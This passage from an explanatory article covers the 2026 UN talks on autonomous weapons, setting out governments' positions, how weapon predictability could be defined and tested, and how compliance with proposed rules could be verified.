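These votes overstate the support for a strict treaty, since a state can favour negotiations without deciding what they should produce. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW members as ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. During the conference, the coalition counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty.

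### What the governments said

Austria told the September meeting that more deliberation would not resolve the disagreements left over from the group's last week. Norway thought negotiators could settle the missing rules on reliability and mission changes during the negotiations. It wanted a binding instrument but was willing to include guidelines. Ukraine supported or was at least open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Its position is notable because it relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia, though a protocol that regulated searching drones would also affect Russia's.

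Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that such weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. His argument about harm resembles Arkin's and has the same weakness, because the benefit depends on the weapons' accuracy and Russia offered no figures. Letting each state choose its methods would also allow an army to treat programming a route to a city as sufficient control.

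In September, the American delegate praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and did not reject a binding agreement, although the United States opposed one in November, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS. He said that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. He proposed several years of work, with subgroups for technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what each country does. The request for technical work is reasonable because the report contains little about tests. But governments had already talked for over ten years, and weapons change faster than the talks progress.

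India also wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. China favoured developing rules by consensus. Türkiye went further, saying that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

Singapore made the best practical case for patience, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. If the CCW fails, supporters can turn to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested, where no single country can block a vote. A text negotiated there would probably be stronger than one from the CCW, but fewer military powers would accept it.

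### How predictable is predictable enough?

Any ban on unpredictable weapons has to specify what people must be able to predict. An operator who launches Harpy over a desert without civilians can predict that it will harm no civilians, but not which radar it will destroy or when. If the "effects" that must be predictable include the exact target and time, the ban would cover almost every weapon that searches for targets. If they include only the kind of target and the harm to civilians, the ban would allow Harpy in this desert and perhaps forbid it over a port. The second meaning fits the law better, since the law restricts whom an attack may harm and does not require an army to know the order in which it will hit its targets.

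A review could measure predictability in this sense by testing the operators along with the weapon.

1. Independent testers choose scenes that resemble the intended setting, including some that neither the manufacturer nor the operators have seen.
2. Trained operators read the manual and write down what the weapon will attack in each scene.
3. The testers run the weapon, or an accurate simulation of it.
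4. They count its wrong attacks, and separately count the attacks that the operators failed to predict.

A recogniser that always mistakes fire engines for missile launchers would be inaccurate but predictable, so a reviewer could approve it for places without fire engines.

The rate of surprises a reviewer should accept depends on how many attacks the weapon can make. Suppose that 1% of its attacks surprise its operators and that the surprises are independent of each other. The chance of at least one surprise is about 5% in 5 attacks, 39% in 50 and 98% in 400. A reviewer who accepts a 5% chance could approve the weapon for five attacks and require someone to check the results before it makes more. "Predictable enough" would then describe the weapon together with its limits on use. Because copies of the weapon can share a fault, the reviewer would also need to limit how many an army sends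 out at once.

### Who would do the testing?

At present each government reviews its own weapons. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to review new weapons, stated that every state would carry out the reviews under its own legal obligations. It also said that nothing in the report should require a state to share source code or training data. Armies have good reasons for secrecy, because an enemy who knew where a recognition system fails could exploit it. But the army that wants a weapon also decides whether it is predictable enough.

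A national body independent of the buyers could reduce this conflict of interest without revealing anything to foreign governments. States could also agree on common test scenarios. The UN's disarmament research institute has compiled realistic scenarios with legal questions and held workshops on them during the September session, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). These exercises test legal reasoning rather than recognition software, but testers could build scenes from them. They would have to keep some scenes secret. Otherwise, manufacturers could train their software to pass, and good scores would be as uninformative as the 99% on MSTAR.

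### Could anyone check compliance?

Outsiders could check some of the proposed rules much more easily than others.

| Rule | What outsiders could examine | How an army could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on shots per weapon | The weapon's design | Launch more weapons |
| The ability to deactivate | The antenna and receiver in captured weapons | Program the weapon to ignore the signal |
| A person approves each attack | Records of the approvals | Alter the records, or approve without looking |
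| No targeting of people | The target classes in captured software | Load different software before an attack |
| A minimum level of reliability | New tests on a captured weapon | Blame damage or unusual conditions |

Some rules about autonomy are not hard to verify. If a drone's wreckage has no antenna for communicating with an operator, as in Zaporizhzhia, then nobody could have recalled it. Finding an antenna would prove less, because a drone with one may still attack on its own. An eyewitness could not tell whether a person had chosen the target, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

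The definition adds to this problem because it depends on capability. If an army can enable a remotely piloted drone to choose targets by loading new software, an inspector who finds no such software learns little about what the drone will be able to do after the inspection. Tamper-resistant records of each attack would help. They could store the image the operator saw, how long the operator took and the software version. An army could still refuse to release them, but its own courts and investigators could use them, and an ally could make access to them a condition of selling the weapons.

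A reliability rule is harder to verify from outside, because investigators would have to count both attacks and mistakes, and armies rarely publish either. Investigators could test a captured drone, but it might fail differently in a laboratory than in smoke or snow. The most practical rule to verify would combine a visible limit, such as one shot per weapon, with a national duty to keep test results and attack records for later inquiries.

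The voluntary exchanges that the United States and India proposed would not verify anything, because each government would choose what to disclose. Other armies might still learn from them how to run better reviews.
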